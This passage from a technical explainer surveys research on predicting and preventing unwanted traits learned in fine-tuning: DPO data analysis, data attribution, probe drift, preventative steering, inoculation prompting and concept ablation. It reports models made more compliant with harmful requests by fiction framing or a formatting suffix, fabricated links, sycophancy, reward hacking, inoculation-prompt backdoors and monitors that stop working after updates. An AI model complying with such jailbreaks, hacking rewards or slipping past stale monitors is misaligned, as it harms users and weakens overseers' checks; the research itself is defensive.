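A developer can also look for problems before training starts. Much of a chat model's behaviour comes from preference data, in which every prompt has a preferred and a rejected answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train on such data, raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) tried to predict what a model would learn from DPO on Dolci, a set of about 260,000 pairs. Ai2, a nonprofit institute, published Dolci as part of its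 fully open OLMo 3 models.

The team first taught Llama-3.1-8B to imitate example answers, the usual stage before DPO, and trained an SAE on activations from its layer 24. They then looked for features that differed between preferred and rejected answers:

1. Run both answers in every pair through the model and record which SAE features are active in each.
2. Cluster the features that tend to be active together. A single feature is often too narrow to correspond to a behaviour.
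3. Group the pairs by the features that appear in either answer, ignoring which answer was preferred. This produces groups of pairs on similar topics without building the result of the comparison into the groups.
4. Within each pair, count +1 for a feature active only in the preferred answer and −1 for a feature active only in the rejected one. Average these values over each feature cluster.
5. Compare the average for one group of pairs with the average for all the others, using Welch's test, which compares two means without assuming that both groups vary equally. Keep a difference only if it has the same sign in two separate halves of the data.

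Suppose the features for refusing a request average −0.3 among pairs about violent fiction and +0.1 elsewhere. The difference is −0.4, so we would expect training to make the model refuse such stories less often. Subtracting the average elsewhere removes differences common to all the data. For example, preferred answers may be longer, and longer answers activate more features whatever their subject.

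To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues had the model answer Dolci prompts before and after DPO and measured how much each feature cluster had changed. The predicted and observed changes had an R² of 0.9, so the predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in change between clusters. This doesn't mean that the method can predict 90% of the behaviours a model will learn. The same SAE supplied both sets of measurements, and the prompts came from the training data. Some agreement was also likely because DPO directly pushes the model towards the preferred answers.

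A second version of the method starts from a type of prompt and looks for which answers to it are favoured in the data. Its R² was only 0.58. The team attributes this weaker result partly to the rarity of the prompts, since a cluster often makes up about 0.1% of the data. But this version found problems that a general test would miss. After DPO, the model had started to flatter users who asked pseudo-profound questions about physics, even though its scores on broad tests of sycophancy had hardly changed.

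The most serious finding was that training on Dolci weakened models' resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. The analysis pointed to pairs in which the preferred answer complied with an unsafe request and the rejected one refused. Many of these pairs used a fictional setting as the excuse. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* gives the example of a prompt about a thriller character with an illegally modified handgun. Before DPO the model refused and redirected the user, but afterwards it tried to help. Standard safety tests confirmed that models complied with more harmful requests after DPO. They also refused fewer harmless ones, so part of the change was a general loss of caution.

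As a further check, the team planted a behaviour by adding goblins to the answers for 5% of the prompts. The trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers, and the method identified the cause. The team also tried several ways to prevent the model from learning such behaviours.

Prediction requires the dataset and the starting model's activations on it, but no access to the training run. Checking the predictions also requires the checkpoint from after training. Ai2 (2026) lists what it had made public for this work: the individual preferred and rejected answers, intermediate checkpoints, training recipes and a standard set of tests. Customers of a closed fine-tuning service already have the dataset because they supply it, so to make predictions they would only need the service to return the starting model's activations on that data.

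### Tracing a behaviour to its examples

Tracing starts from a behaviour that has already appeared. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* investigated one in OLMo 2 7B, an earlier Ai2 model. The model refused a request to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, both before and after DPO. But when the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)", the DPO-trained model complied in 95% of its answers. The same pattern appeared when other harmful requests included a formatting instruction.

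The researchers collected 150 prompts on which the two checkpoints behaved differently in this way. They ran both checkpoints' answers through the earlier checkpoint, averaged the activations over each answer, and subtracted the refusing answer's average from the complying answer's. They used the mean of these differences as a direction for the behaviour. Adding it to the earlier checkpoint's activations made that checkpoint comply with harmful requests, but only when a formatting instruction was present, so the direction had captured the specific behaviour and not just a general willingness to comply.

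They then computed a similar difference, preferred minus rejected, for each of the 378,000 pairs in the DPO data. They ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between this difference and the behaviour's direction, which measures how closely the two point the same way. Most of the top-ranked pairs had a harmful prompt, often with detailed instructions about tone or format, and a preferred answer that complied.

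A ranking can't prove that these pairs caused the behaviour, so the team changed the data and repeated the DPO training. Compared with training on the original data:

- Removing the top 30,000 pairs reduced the behaviour by 63%.
- Keeping those pairs but swapping the preferred and rejected labels reduced it by 78%, with a slight loss in mathematics.
- Twenty language models had written the answers, and removing every pair that involved the four most implicated models reduced the behaviour by 84%.

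The last intervention may have removed far more data than the first. If all 20 models had contributed equally, over a third of the pairs would have included an answer from one of those four.

When the team removed 30,000 pairs, ranking the data with the probe worked better than ranking it with an AI judge that scored the answers for toxicity or with a method based on gradients. Both alternatives did better than the probe when the team removed far fewer pairs. Ranking the full dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge, not counting the cost of building the probe. To find their 150 prompts, the researchers tried 8,000, and for each one they generated and scored 100 answers from each checkpoint with the formatting instruction and 100 without it. Those 3.2 million answers probably cost more than any of the rankings.

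The ranking requires two saved checkpoints and the training data used between them. Apollo suggested almost exactly this for its pilot with neighbouring checkpoints. Confirming the cause requires retraining on altered data, which Apollo didn't request.

### Splitting a gradient into features

A researcher can also examine what a single example would teach at a given moment. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* uses the example of a text that does simple arithmetic in pirate speech. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic and also learns to talk like a pirate all the time. The loss is a single number and can't separate the two lessons, but the gradient can, with the help of an SAE. Each feature f gets a score:

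score of f = average over tokens of z_f × (g · d_f)

Here z_f is the feature's strength at a token, d_f is its direction, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the residual stream at that token. As with a persona vector, a negative score means training on the text tends to strengthen the feature.

Suppose an arithmetic feature has strength 2 at some token, and the gradient's dot product with its direction is −0.3. The feature's contribution is the product of the two, −0.6. A pirate-speech feature with strength 3 and a dot product of −0.2 also contributes −0.6, so the model learns both from the text to the same degree. Goodfire's analysis also found lessons that nobody would have chosen, including the use of encouraging language and of transitional phrases beginning with "So".

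Goodfire calls this approach "somewhat hacky", and it can overlook a concept that the text would introduce for the first time. If a feature isn't active anywhere in the text, its strength is zero, so its score is zero however strongly the gradient points in its direction. Feature directions also overlap, so the scores can count the same part of the gradient more than once.

A saved checkpoint is enough for this analysis if the researcher can run the example through it, compute the same loss and do a backward pass. That requires access to gradients, which companies guard more closely than activations. To see what every batch teaches the model, the researcher would need live access to the run or a checkpoint for each step. Goodfire plans to offer live views of the concepts that training is strengthening or weakening. Removing the pirate lesson while keeping the arithmetic would mean changing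 the run itself. Simply deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails because the model learns the lesson another way.

### When a direction goes stale

These methods use directions taken from one version of a model, but training keeps changing the model. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open-weight models, froze the probes, and tested them after 12 kinds of update to the models. Duan scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. After LoRA fine-tuning, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases. Probes for private information were the most fragile, while probes for refusal held up well.

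Probes retrained on the updated model recovered most of the lost performance, so the information had usually survived but moved to a different direction. Duan also found a repair that needed no new labels. It ran the same texts through both versions of the model and fitted a map between the two sets of activations, which fixed all 111 stale cases in the repair test.

A probe can keep working after the direction it reads has turned quite far. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compared four base models with later models trained from them. The direction separating safe from unsafe requests had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the original probes lost at most 0.011 AUC on the main test. Even at 35 degrees, the old and new directions have a cosine similarity of 0.82, so they still overlap a great deal.

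Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, found persona vectors in OLMo-3-7B after 0.22% of its pretraining. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final ones, but they could still steer the finished model. However, steering is an easier test than monitoring, because a vector that partly overlaps with the right direction can push a model towards a trait and still measure it poorly.

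Results from reinforcement learning are mixed. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Qu (2026) prepared a monitor on an early checkpoint of a coding model. The monitor still detected reward hacking after training had made hacking more common. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 as a model trained on a coding reward, and refitting the probe at each checkpoint recovered only about half of that loss. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probe performance fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps.

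A probe may still rank examples well after a model update even though its alarm threshold no longer works. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same but more harmless prompts cross the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested this on 16 updates to public models. In the worst case, a threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts flagged 15%. In every case where the false-alarm rate at least doubled or halved, AUC, which measures ranking, changed by no more than 0.006. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought false alarms back to the target in all nine cases from the first phase of the study.

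The seven-trait monitor had similar trouble. On runs that updated all of a model's weights instead of a LoRA adapter, it still ranked checkpoints well but missed over a fifth of the dangerous ones. It also failed on models that were already misaligned at the start, and recalibration didn't fix this. A company would therefore need to start monitoring from a model it had good reason to trust.

During a long training run, researchers should expect to recheck their directions and thresholds regularly, so they need activations from recent checkpoints as well as the first one. If they refit a direction each time, a different reading may come from the new direction rather than from a change in the model. Continuing to use the old direction alongside the new one makes this easier to spot.

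### Misleading labels

SAE features can also become outdated as a model is trained further. Tsatsos cites work by Galichin and colleagues in which SAEs trained on base models reconstructed the activations of the matching chat models 7 to 8% less accurately. The old features still mattered in the chat models but were active in different patterns, so a label written for the base model may no longer fit.

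A label can be wrong from the start. In the Dolci study, GPT-5-mini described each cluster from a random sample of its examples, so it could easily miss a rare use. SAEs also tend to split a broad concept into narrow features. One might respond to bold text in web formatting and another to bold text in scientific documents. If both are labeled "bold text", a researcher who follows just one could wrongly conclude that the model's use of bold hadn't changed.

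A probe's name can also misdescribe what it detects. Tsatsos tested probes for harmful requests and found that they flagged 29 to 42% of prompts that sounded harmful but weren't, so the probes were partly detecting alarming language.

An accurate label can leave out what matters most. The Dolci analysis found a cluster of prompts asking for resources on sensitive topics, where training made the model include many more links. The researchers inspected the trained model's answers and found that it had made up almost all of the links. The description "adds links to resources" would be accurate, but on its own it would make the change look like an improvement.

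## How does preventative steering work, and when does it fail?

When a developer learns before training that a dataset will teach an unwanted trait, preventative steering is a way to train on the full dataset and still keep the trait out. A hook adds the trait's persona vector to the model's activations during training only. Deleting the examples responsible is the simplest remedy, but it works only if the developer can find them, and it loses whatever else they would have taught.

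### Adding a trait to keep it out

At the chosen layer, the hook replaces each activation h with

h′ = h + εv

where v is the persona vector and ε sets the strength. Grant and colleagues add v after the 20th of the 28 layers in Qwen2.5-7B, at every token. The vector stays fixed while the optimizer trains a LoRA adapter.

Adding an evil vector to a model's activations during training can keep the model from becoming evil, because training changes the weights only to correct errors in the model's predictions. Evil text is easier to predict from activations that lie further along the evil direction. Without the vector, the optimizer has to change the weights to move the activations there, and those changes remain after training. Adding the vector moves the activations directly, which leaves less error for the optimizer to correct by changing the weights.

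As a simple example, suppose a model has one trainable weight, w, which is its own component along v and starts at 1. Suppose also that the model predicts the training text best when the total component, w + ε, is 5. If the loss is ½(5 − w − ε)², the push on w is the negative gradient, 5 − w − ε.

| Strength ε | Total component at the start | Loss at the start | Push on w | w after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
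| 0 | 1 | 8 | 4, upward | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 7 | 2 | −2, downward | −1 |

With no vector, training raises w to 5 and the model learns the trait. At ε = 4, the vector supplies all of that increase, so w does not change. At ε = 6, the vector overshoots and the optimizer lowers w to compensate. Once the developer removes the vector, the model has less of the trait than it had before training.

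In this example w always ends at 5 − ε, wherever it began. A model that already had the trait, with w = 5, would end at 1 if trained with ε = 4. So steering should be able to remove an existing trait as well as prevent a new one.

A real model has many more ways to fit the training data. Evil text differs from ordinary text along many directions, and v is only one of them. The adapter also modifies the eight layers after layer 20, where the vector is added, so training could make the model write evil answers without changing the activation at layer 20.

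### What steering did to an "evil" model

Grant and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on their malicious advice, then removed the steering vector and asked the model 20 open questions, ten times each. A judge scored every answer for evil from 0 to 100. The original model scored 0, and training without a defence raised the average to 91.7. With steering, the average was 63.3 at ε = 1, 33.3 at ε = 2 and 2.8 at ε = 9. Scores at ε = 2 varied widely, and 30% of the answers still scored 50 or more.

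Steering with a random vector of the same length left the score at 98% of the undefended model's, and steering with a sycophancy vector left it at 95%, so merely disturbing the activations doesn't protect the model. The measured protection also depended on the system prompt used in testing. All the models were trained with the prompt "You are an LLM chatbot." Testing only with Qwen's default system prompt would have made the defence look nearly complete, because switching to that prompt cut the steered model's score from 33.3 to 4.8, while the undefended model's fell by only 6.7 points.

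To test whether the vector reverses the push on a real model, the team computed the cosine similarity between the evil vector and the negative gradient at layer 20, which is the direction in which training would move the activation. The cosine is positive when training amplifies the trait and negative when training weakens it. Averaged over the tokens of 200 training examples, it was +0.0122 without the vector and −0.0214 with the vector at ε = 2. Both values are small because most of the gradient is unrelated to evil, but the one-weight example predicts this change of sign when the vector overshoots. After training, the steered model's own activations were 7.0 units lower along the evil direction than the original model's, while the undefended model's were 5.7 units higher.

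The prediction about existing traits also held. The team took a model that training had already given an evil score of 91.7 and trained it further on the same data. Compared with further training without a defence, steering lowered the score by 8.9 points at ε = 0.5 and by 88.4 at ε = 9. At every strength tested in both settings, the reduction was within 2.8 points of the increase that the same strength had prevented in the original model. As in the example, the effect of steering depended on ε and hardly at all on the model's starting score.

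The downward push faded during training, from −0.0226 to −0.0040 (measured on 100 examples instead of 200), because the model had adjusted to the vector. When the team ran the same weights without the vector, the upward push had grown from 0.0122 to 0.0308. If a developer removed the vector and kept training on similar data, we should expect the model to start learning the trait, so every later stage that used such data would need its own defence.

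The one-weight example doesn't explain what happens at low strengths. At ε = 1, the average push along the vector was downward when training began, yet the model reached an evil score of 63.3. It must have learned much of the trait in some other way. Consistent with this, less than 8% of the vector's effect on the gradient, measured by squared size, lay along the evil direction. In separate experiments, Grant and colleagues forced the gradient's sign along the vector and found that the direction affects learning but accounts for only part of the defence.

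The gradient is still useful as a quick check before training, since it takes one forward and backward pass over a few hundred examples. It suggested that the evil vector would protect against sycophancy but that the sycophancy vector wouldn't protect against evil. Training confirmed both. At strength 5, the evil vector cut sycophancy from 94.1 to 59.2, while the sycophancy vector left evil at 81.4. But the size of the gradient's shift is a poor guide to how well the defence works. Of the four models trained on the evil data, Llama-3.1-8B had the largest shift, but its evil score was still 55.8.

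### Does the vector "explain away" the trait?

A common account is that the vector "explains away" the evil in the data. If the vector already makes evil text likely, the model's remaining errors have less to do with evil, so the model has less evil to learn. If so, adding the vector should lower the loss on the training text.

Grant and colleagues tested the prediction on the untrained model. The average loss per token was 3.703 without a vector. As they increased the vector's strength, ε, the loss fell slightly, reached its minimum at ε = 0.75, and then rose to 3.968 at ε = 2, about the same as with a random vector of equal length. Yet the defence kept improving up to ε = 9, so a strong vector can't work just by making the training text easier to predict. Higher loss doesn't protect the model either, because the random vector raised the loss about as much but barely protected the model.

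The minimum near 0.75 is no coincidence. Since the hook adds εv at every token, the chain rule gives

dL/dε = sum over tokens of (gradient of L at the token's activation) · v

As the steering vector gets stronger, the loss falls until the summed push along v reaches zero. Beyond that point, the loss rises and training pushes the trait down. In the one-weight example, the push is zero at ε = 4, and at ε = 6 the loss is 2 and the push is −2. "Explaining away" is therefore a fair description of what a weak vector does, but a strong one supplies more of the trait than the data contain, so the model learns to compensate.

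The explanation could still hold for part of the text. A strong vector might make the evil words easier to predict and the surrounding words harder, but Grant and colleagues averaged the loss over whole answers, which would hide this difference. They leave measuring the loss separately on the evil words and the surrounding words to future work.

### Asking for the trait in a prompt

Inoculation prompting applies the same idea with words. The developer adds an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples and removes it when the model is deployed. The method needs no access to activations. Tan and colleagues, one of two teams that introduced it in 2025, used it through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

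The "explaining away" account fits prompts better than steering vectors. In Grant and colleagues' test, evil prompts lowered the loss from 3.703 to 3.358 and brought the gradient's component along the evil vector close to zero without reversing its sign.

Comparing the two methods fairly is difficult because strengthening either one also blocks more harmless learning. Raising ε strengthens a vector. Prompts defend best when every example has the same one. The evil score was 1.7 with a single prompt, 31.6 with three prompts drawn at random, and 75.7 with ten. To match the methods, Grant and colleagues used a version of the data in which every answer was in capital letters. A selective defence should block the evil trait but let the model learn the capitals. They chose the smallest set of prompts that preserved at least half of the capitalisation, then the vector strength that came closest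 to preserving the same amount. The table gives trait scores after training at these matched settings, except in the last row, which reuses the settings from the first row.

| Model and trait | No defence | Preventative steering | Inoculation prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, evil | 91.7 | 33.3 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, evil | 92.6 | 62.5 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, evil | 90.4 | 42.2 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, evil | 90.9 | 55.8 | 0.9 |
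| Qwen2.5-7B, sycophancy | 94.2 | 37.1 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hallucination | 99.3 | 86.0 | 60.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, already evil before this training | 91.4 | 30.4 | 90.7 |

A prompt prevented a new trait about as well as the vector did, or much better. The two Llama models were not closely matched, since the prompted model kept 83% of the capitalisation and the steered model kept 97%. But raising the steering strength to 9 lowered Llama's evil score only to 23.1, and its answers became noticeably less coherent.

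The last row shows the opposite pattern. Prompts barely helped with a model that was already evil, and no set of one to ten prompts lowered its score by more than 1.6 points. They helped slightly more with a mildly evil model that had a score of 34.3. Single prompts lowered that score to 25.5 on average, but training on the same mild data without any defense also lowered it, to 30.3. Steering lowered it to 2.1. This is probably because an evil model already predicts evil text well, so a prompt can't improve those predictions much, whereas the vector itself creates a push toward lower scores.

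A prompt also has to be able to bring out the trait in the first place. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, tested three cases in which it couldn't:

- Llama-3.1-70B learned to write French in a cipher it didn't know. The aim was for it to learn French without the cipher.
- A safety-trained Qwen model, which refused to write hate speech when prompted, learned from hateful answers written in capitals. The aim was to learn only the capitals.
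- A base model, which follows instructions unreliably, learned from sycophantic answers in capitals, again with the aim of learning only the capitals.

Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods in these tests. Preventative steering worked in the first two but failed to suppress sycophancy in the base model.

Training with an inoculation prompt can also leave triggers for bad behavior in the model. Riché and colleagues found that a model trained this way sometimes misbehaved when it later saw a similar prompt, even a harmless one. For example, "You are not a malicious, evil assistant" could bring the trait back. They call these triggers "surprising backdoors", and a test with an ordinary system prompt would miss them.

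Their own alternative replaces the prompt or vector with a LoRA adapter. They train this adapter on examples of the unwanted trait alone, keep it attached but frozen while a second adapter learns the task, and discard it when training ends. This worked in all three of the hard cases, and the basic version left no new backdoors that the team could find. Averaged over nine tests, the method suppressed unwanted traits more strongly than steering but also lost more of the wanted ones. The confidence intervals were wide, so the size of any overall advantage is uncertain. The method doesn't require reading or changing activations directly, but the service would have to let customers train one adapter with another attached.

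### Steering against emergent misalignment

The datasets that cause emergent misalignment are less overtly evil than the malicious-advice data, and a developer may have good reason to want the narrow skill they teach. Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four such datasets, one of insecure code and three of harmful advice about law, medicine and security. They steered with an evil vector at strength 5. Extracting the vector took less than an hour on one GPU.

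The experiments compared steering with several other defences, including mixing safe examples into the training data. In the table, "broad" is the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, and "narrow" is the percentage of misaligned answers on the subject of the training data. A good defence lowers the broad percentage without changing the narrow one.

| Training data | Broad, no defence | Broad, steering | Broad, selected safe data | Narrow, no defence | Narrow, steering | Narrow, selected safe data |
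|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 51.6 | 51.3 | 52.8 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 22.7 | 3.9 | 21.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 51.7 | 29.7 | 52.4 |
| Security | 26.3 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 16.8 | 6.2 | 18.2 |

Steering reduced emergent misalignment by 96.6% on average, more than any other method tested, but the model still learned the intended narrow behavior only when trained on code. The trade-off was sharper on the larger Qwen2.5-32B, where steering nearly eliminated broad misalignment on all four datasets but also reduced narrow misalignment after the medical training from 64.3% to 3.2%.

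Losing harmful medical advice is not a problem in itself, but the same thing could happen to a customer whose legitimate purpose overlaps with the unwanted trait, such as training a model to write convincing villains. If a fictional villain's speech and a real threat both lie along the evil vector, steering with that vector can't separate them.

Lowering the steering strength sometimes helps. On the medical data, strength 1.5 still cut broad misalignment by 93% and kept almost all of the narrow learning. On the legal data, even strength 1 prevented two fifths of the narrow learning and left broad misalignment at 9.5%. On code, strength 1 made 55% of general answers incoherent, compared with 19% without a defence. No strength suited all four datasets, so users will probably need to test several on each new dataset.

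Kaczér and colleagues judged the selected safe data best overall. To select it, they started from a general collection of harmless questions and answers and compared how well an aligned model and misaligned models predicted each answer. If the aligned model's loss is 1.0 and the misaligned models' average is 1.5, the gap is half the aligned loss, so the example scores about 0.5. Misaligned models predict high-scoring examples poorly by comparison, so training on those examples works against misalignment. They removed refusals, which had made the trained models less coherent, and added the highest-scoring remaining examples, in an amount equal to 5% of the original data. The misaligned models used for scoring had never trained on the dataset under test.

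Adding safe examples to the training data cut broad misalignment by 94.3%, nearly as much as steering, and kept the narrow learning on all four datasets. It also needs no hook, so a customer could add the examples to the file before uploading it. But the steered models gave fewer incoherent general answers, 2 to 6% against 11 to 15% with the safe data. Each of these figures comes from a single run.

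Inoculation prompting did much worse here than in Grant and colleagues' tests, cutting broad misalignment by only about 42% on the 7B model and 80% on the 32B. This may be because Kaczér and colleagues used one general instruction to be evil, although the harm in their training answers was deliberately subtle. Grant and colleagues' prompts described their openly cruel data quite closely. Differences in prompts can therefore lead two studies to rank the same methods in opposite orders.

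Steering didn't impair learning on tasks with nothing evil to learn. Models learned arithmetic with the plus and times signs swapped about as well with steering as without it. Steering also raised accuracy on questions in Faroese, a language with 70,000 speakers, from 40.7% to 48.9% over five runs. The team doesn't know why, but suggests that the vector may prevent overfitting.

### Why reinforcement learning is harder

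All the successes so far come from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce fixed answers. Kaczér and colleagues also tried steering during reinforcement learning, using a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, and 1,000 primary-school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K dataset. Accuracy on 100 held-out problems started at 66.3%, and ordinary reinforcement learning raised it to 90.7%. Training with the evil vector at strength 1 left accuracy almost unchanged at 66.0%, and at strength 5 accuracy fell to 38.3%. These are averages over three runs that varied widely.

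Steering probably failed here because a model in reinforcement learning generates its own training data. In supervised fine-tuning, the steering vector changes how the weights respond to a text but can't change the text. In these runs, the steered model produced the attempts, and if few were correct, training had few good ones to reinforce. The reward collapsed during the steered runs.

Other defences performed well on the same test. The inoculation prompt gave 91.0% accuracy, and mixing in safe examples gave 91.3% or more at most of the proportions tried. Riché and colleagues cite a report that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75 to 90% in production reinforcement learning. However, a prompt that permits cheating can lead the model to cheat more during reinforcement learning.

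One possible fix is to leave the vector off while the model writes its attempts and switch it on only to compute the update. Azarbal and colleagues have done something similar with prompts, discouraging a behaviour while the model wrote and encouraging it during the update. Kaczér and colleagues don't report testing this with a vector, and a developer would need control over both stages to do so. The arithmetic data also contained no unwanted trait, so we don't know how well steering would suppress reward hacking if the training itself worked.

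### Traits that resist the vector

Hallucination, the tendency to make things up, is the trait that steering handles worst. Grant and colleagues trained models on invented answers, and steering Qwen2.5-7B at strength 9 lowered its hallucination score only from 99.3 to 86.0. On Qwen3-4B, steering at strength 3 made almost no difference, with scores of 99.2 and 98.5. A partial explanation is that the gradient on Qwen3-4B pointed away from the hallucination vector even without steering, so there was no push toward hallucination to reverse. On Qwen2.5-7B, however, the gradient did reverse, and the defence was still weak.

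*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same result in three models. At the highest steering strength used, 3, their hallucination scores were still 70.0, 77.3 and 94.6.

*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (Chen and Arditi, 2025) reports a more encouraging result from teaching a model true facts. Chen and Arditi fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each rephrased as 20 questions and answers. Such training can encourage hallucination because the model can't tell a new fact from an invented one when its earlier training supports neither.

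The model knew about 6% of the facts before fine-tuning and 93% afterwards, but it also hallucinated more. Preventative steering at strength 1.25 kept hallucination at its original level, a score of about 20, and the model still got 79% of the facts right. Steering the finished model to the same level of hallucination reduced its accuracy to 37% and also damaged its general knowledge. Steering during training is therefore much better than steering afterwards for teaching a model facts without making it hallucinate more, though 14 points of accuracy is still a significant loss.

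Two differences could explain why the vector worked for Chen and Arditi. They added vectors at every layer, while Grant and colleagues and Tang and colleagues added them at one layer. Chen and Arditi's training data also consisted of true statements, so hallucination was a side effect of the training rather than its main content. Testing each difference separately would show which matters.

Sometimes there is no usable vector. When Grant and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to be evil, nearly all of its 1,000 responses were refusals, and the judge rated none as evil. Subtracting the activations for ordinary answers gave a direction for refusing, which failed as a defence. The team got around this by running evil text from Qwen2.5-14B through Qwen3-4B and recording the activations. Well-defended frontier models would probably refuse too, so an outside researcher may need to submit text written by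 another model and get back the resulting activations.

### What else the vector changes

Stronger steering blocks more of the trait, but it can also block harmless lessons in the same data. In the test with capital letters, an undefended Qwen2.5-7B wrote 98.5% of its letters in capitals after training. This fell to 96.5% at steering strength ε = 1, 57.9% at ε = 2 and 11.5% at ε = 3, where the evil score was still 18.4. No strength let the model learn the capitals well while learning hardly any of the evil. A single inoculation prompt also blocked the capitals, leaving 2.4%. At ε = 100 and above, the evil score fell close to zero only because the vector left the model unable to write coherent text.

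How much learning a prompt blocks depends partly on which tokens count towards the loss. Grant and colleagues trained a model on Spanish answers in capitals, with a prompt that asked only for Spanish. When the loss covered every token, the model kept 35% of the capitalisation. When it covered only the response, as in OpenAI's service, the model kept 92%. Their main results for "evil" held under either choice.

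Preventative steering can also lower a trait when the training data do not promote it, as the one-weight example predicts. If the model already fits the data, adding v makes it overshoot, and training pushes the trait below its starting level. Chen and Arditi saw this when they steered during training on correct medical answers and on text the model had written itself. Sycophancy and hallucination fell from their original levels to about zero, while evil stayed at zero. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, barely moved.

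A test of knowledge can't detect every change that steering causes, so Tang and colleagues also measured how often steered models complied with harmful requests. Steering against hallucination changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, compliance fell from 61.0% to 22.0% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 72.3% to 4.4% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 91.2% to 6.3% on Qwen2.5-14B. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points within any series of runs, and coherence held steady.

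Some of this effect probably came from offsetting harm caused by the training data. Training on the hallucination data had made the models much more compliant. Llama's compliance was 61% after that training, but only 8% after training on the sycophancy data. The vector may have prevented this increase without making the models safer than they were originally.

Steering against sycophancy had smaller, mixed effects. On Llama, compliance rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on HarmBench but fell from 8.5% to about 6.5% on XSTest, another set of unsafe requests. On Qwen2.5-14B, compliance stayed at 48% on HarmBench but rose from 42% to 59% on XSTest. A developer who tested this model only with MMLU and HarmBench would have missed that increase. Each figure is from one run, so the smaller changes could be noise.

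## What happens when a concept is removed during training?

Concept-ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) does the opposite of preventative steering. During training, the hook removes an unwanted concept from the activations, so the model has to learn its task without that concept.

### How CAFT works

Preventative steering requires someone to name the trait in advance. CAFT instead looks for the unwanted concept in the changes that fine-tuning makes to the model. Riché and colleagues describe the steps of CAFT and test it against their own inoculation adapters.

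1. Fine-tune the model on the task in the ordinary way. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on the same texts and subtract one set of activations from the other.
2. Look for candidate directions in the differences. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the differences vary most. SAE features are the alternative.
3. For each candidate, collect the passages that activate it most. A person or a language model reads them and decides whether they express the unwanted concept.
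4. Fine-tune the original model, with hooks that project the chosen directions out of the residual stream in every forward pass.
5. Remove the hooks.

Riché and colleagues changed the first step. A model fine-tuned on the task data has learned the wanted trait as well as the unwanted one, so they used a model with an adapter trained on the unwanted trait alone. At each of three layers they kept the top five principal components. A language model read the 20 passages that activated each component most strongly in each direction and scored their relevance to the concept from 0 to 100. They removed the components that scored at least 70 and left a layer unchanged if none of its components did.

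For one direction u of length one, the hook uses the removal formula from the earlier example:

h′ = h − (h · u)u

To remove several directions, the developer first replaces them with an equivalent set of perpendicular directions so that the hook doesn't subtract anything twice. The hook then subtracts the projection onto each.

### Why earlier layers get no signal

The projection is part of the forward pass, so the backward pass goes through it too. In matrix form, h′ = (I − uuᵀ)h, where I is the matrix that leaves a vector unchanged. If g is the gradient of the loss at h′, the chain rule gives the gradient at h:

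(I − uuᵀ)ᵀg = g − (g · u)u

The backward pass therefore loses the same component as the forward pass. With u = (0.6, 0.8, 0), a gradient of (−0.3, −0.4, 0.2) has a projection of −0.5 onto u, and subtracting −0.5u leaves (0, 0, 0.2). Moving h along u doesn't change h′, so it can't change the loss, and the layers before the hook get no gradient that would train them to represent the concept along u.

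The block is incomplete because layers before the hook can still use u to compute results that reach the hook along another direction, and layers after the hook can write u back into the stream. Placing hooks at several layers reduces both problems but doesn't eliminate them.

The one-weight example used for preventative steering shows how the two methods differ. The model fits the data best when its component along the trait is 5, and its weight w starts at 1. Ablation holds the component at 0 whatever w is, so changing w cannot improve the fit, and training leaves w at 1. It would also leave w at 5 if w had started there. We should therefore expect CAFT to prevent a new trait but not to remove an existing one, whereas steering can remove one. Unlike steering, CAFT has no strength to tune, but the developer still has to choose directions and layers.

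The drawback is that the loss is stuck at ½ × 5² = 12.5, compared with 8 at the start of training without a defence. In a real model, the optimizer will change other weights to reduce that loss, and whether CAFT works depends on what those weights learn.

### Taking the concept out of the gradient alone

A developer could instead leave the activations unchanged and project u out of the gradient during the backward pass. However, the later layers still receive the concept and can learn to rely on it more.

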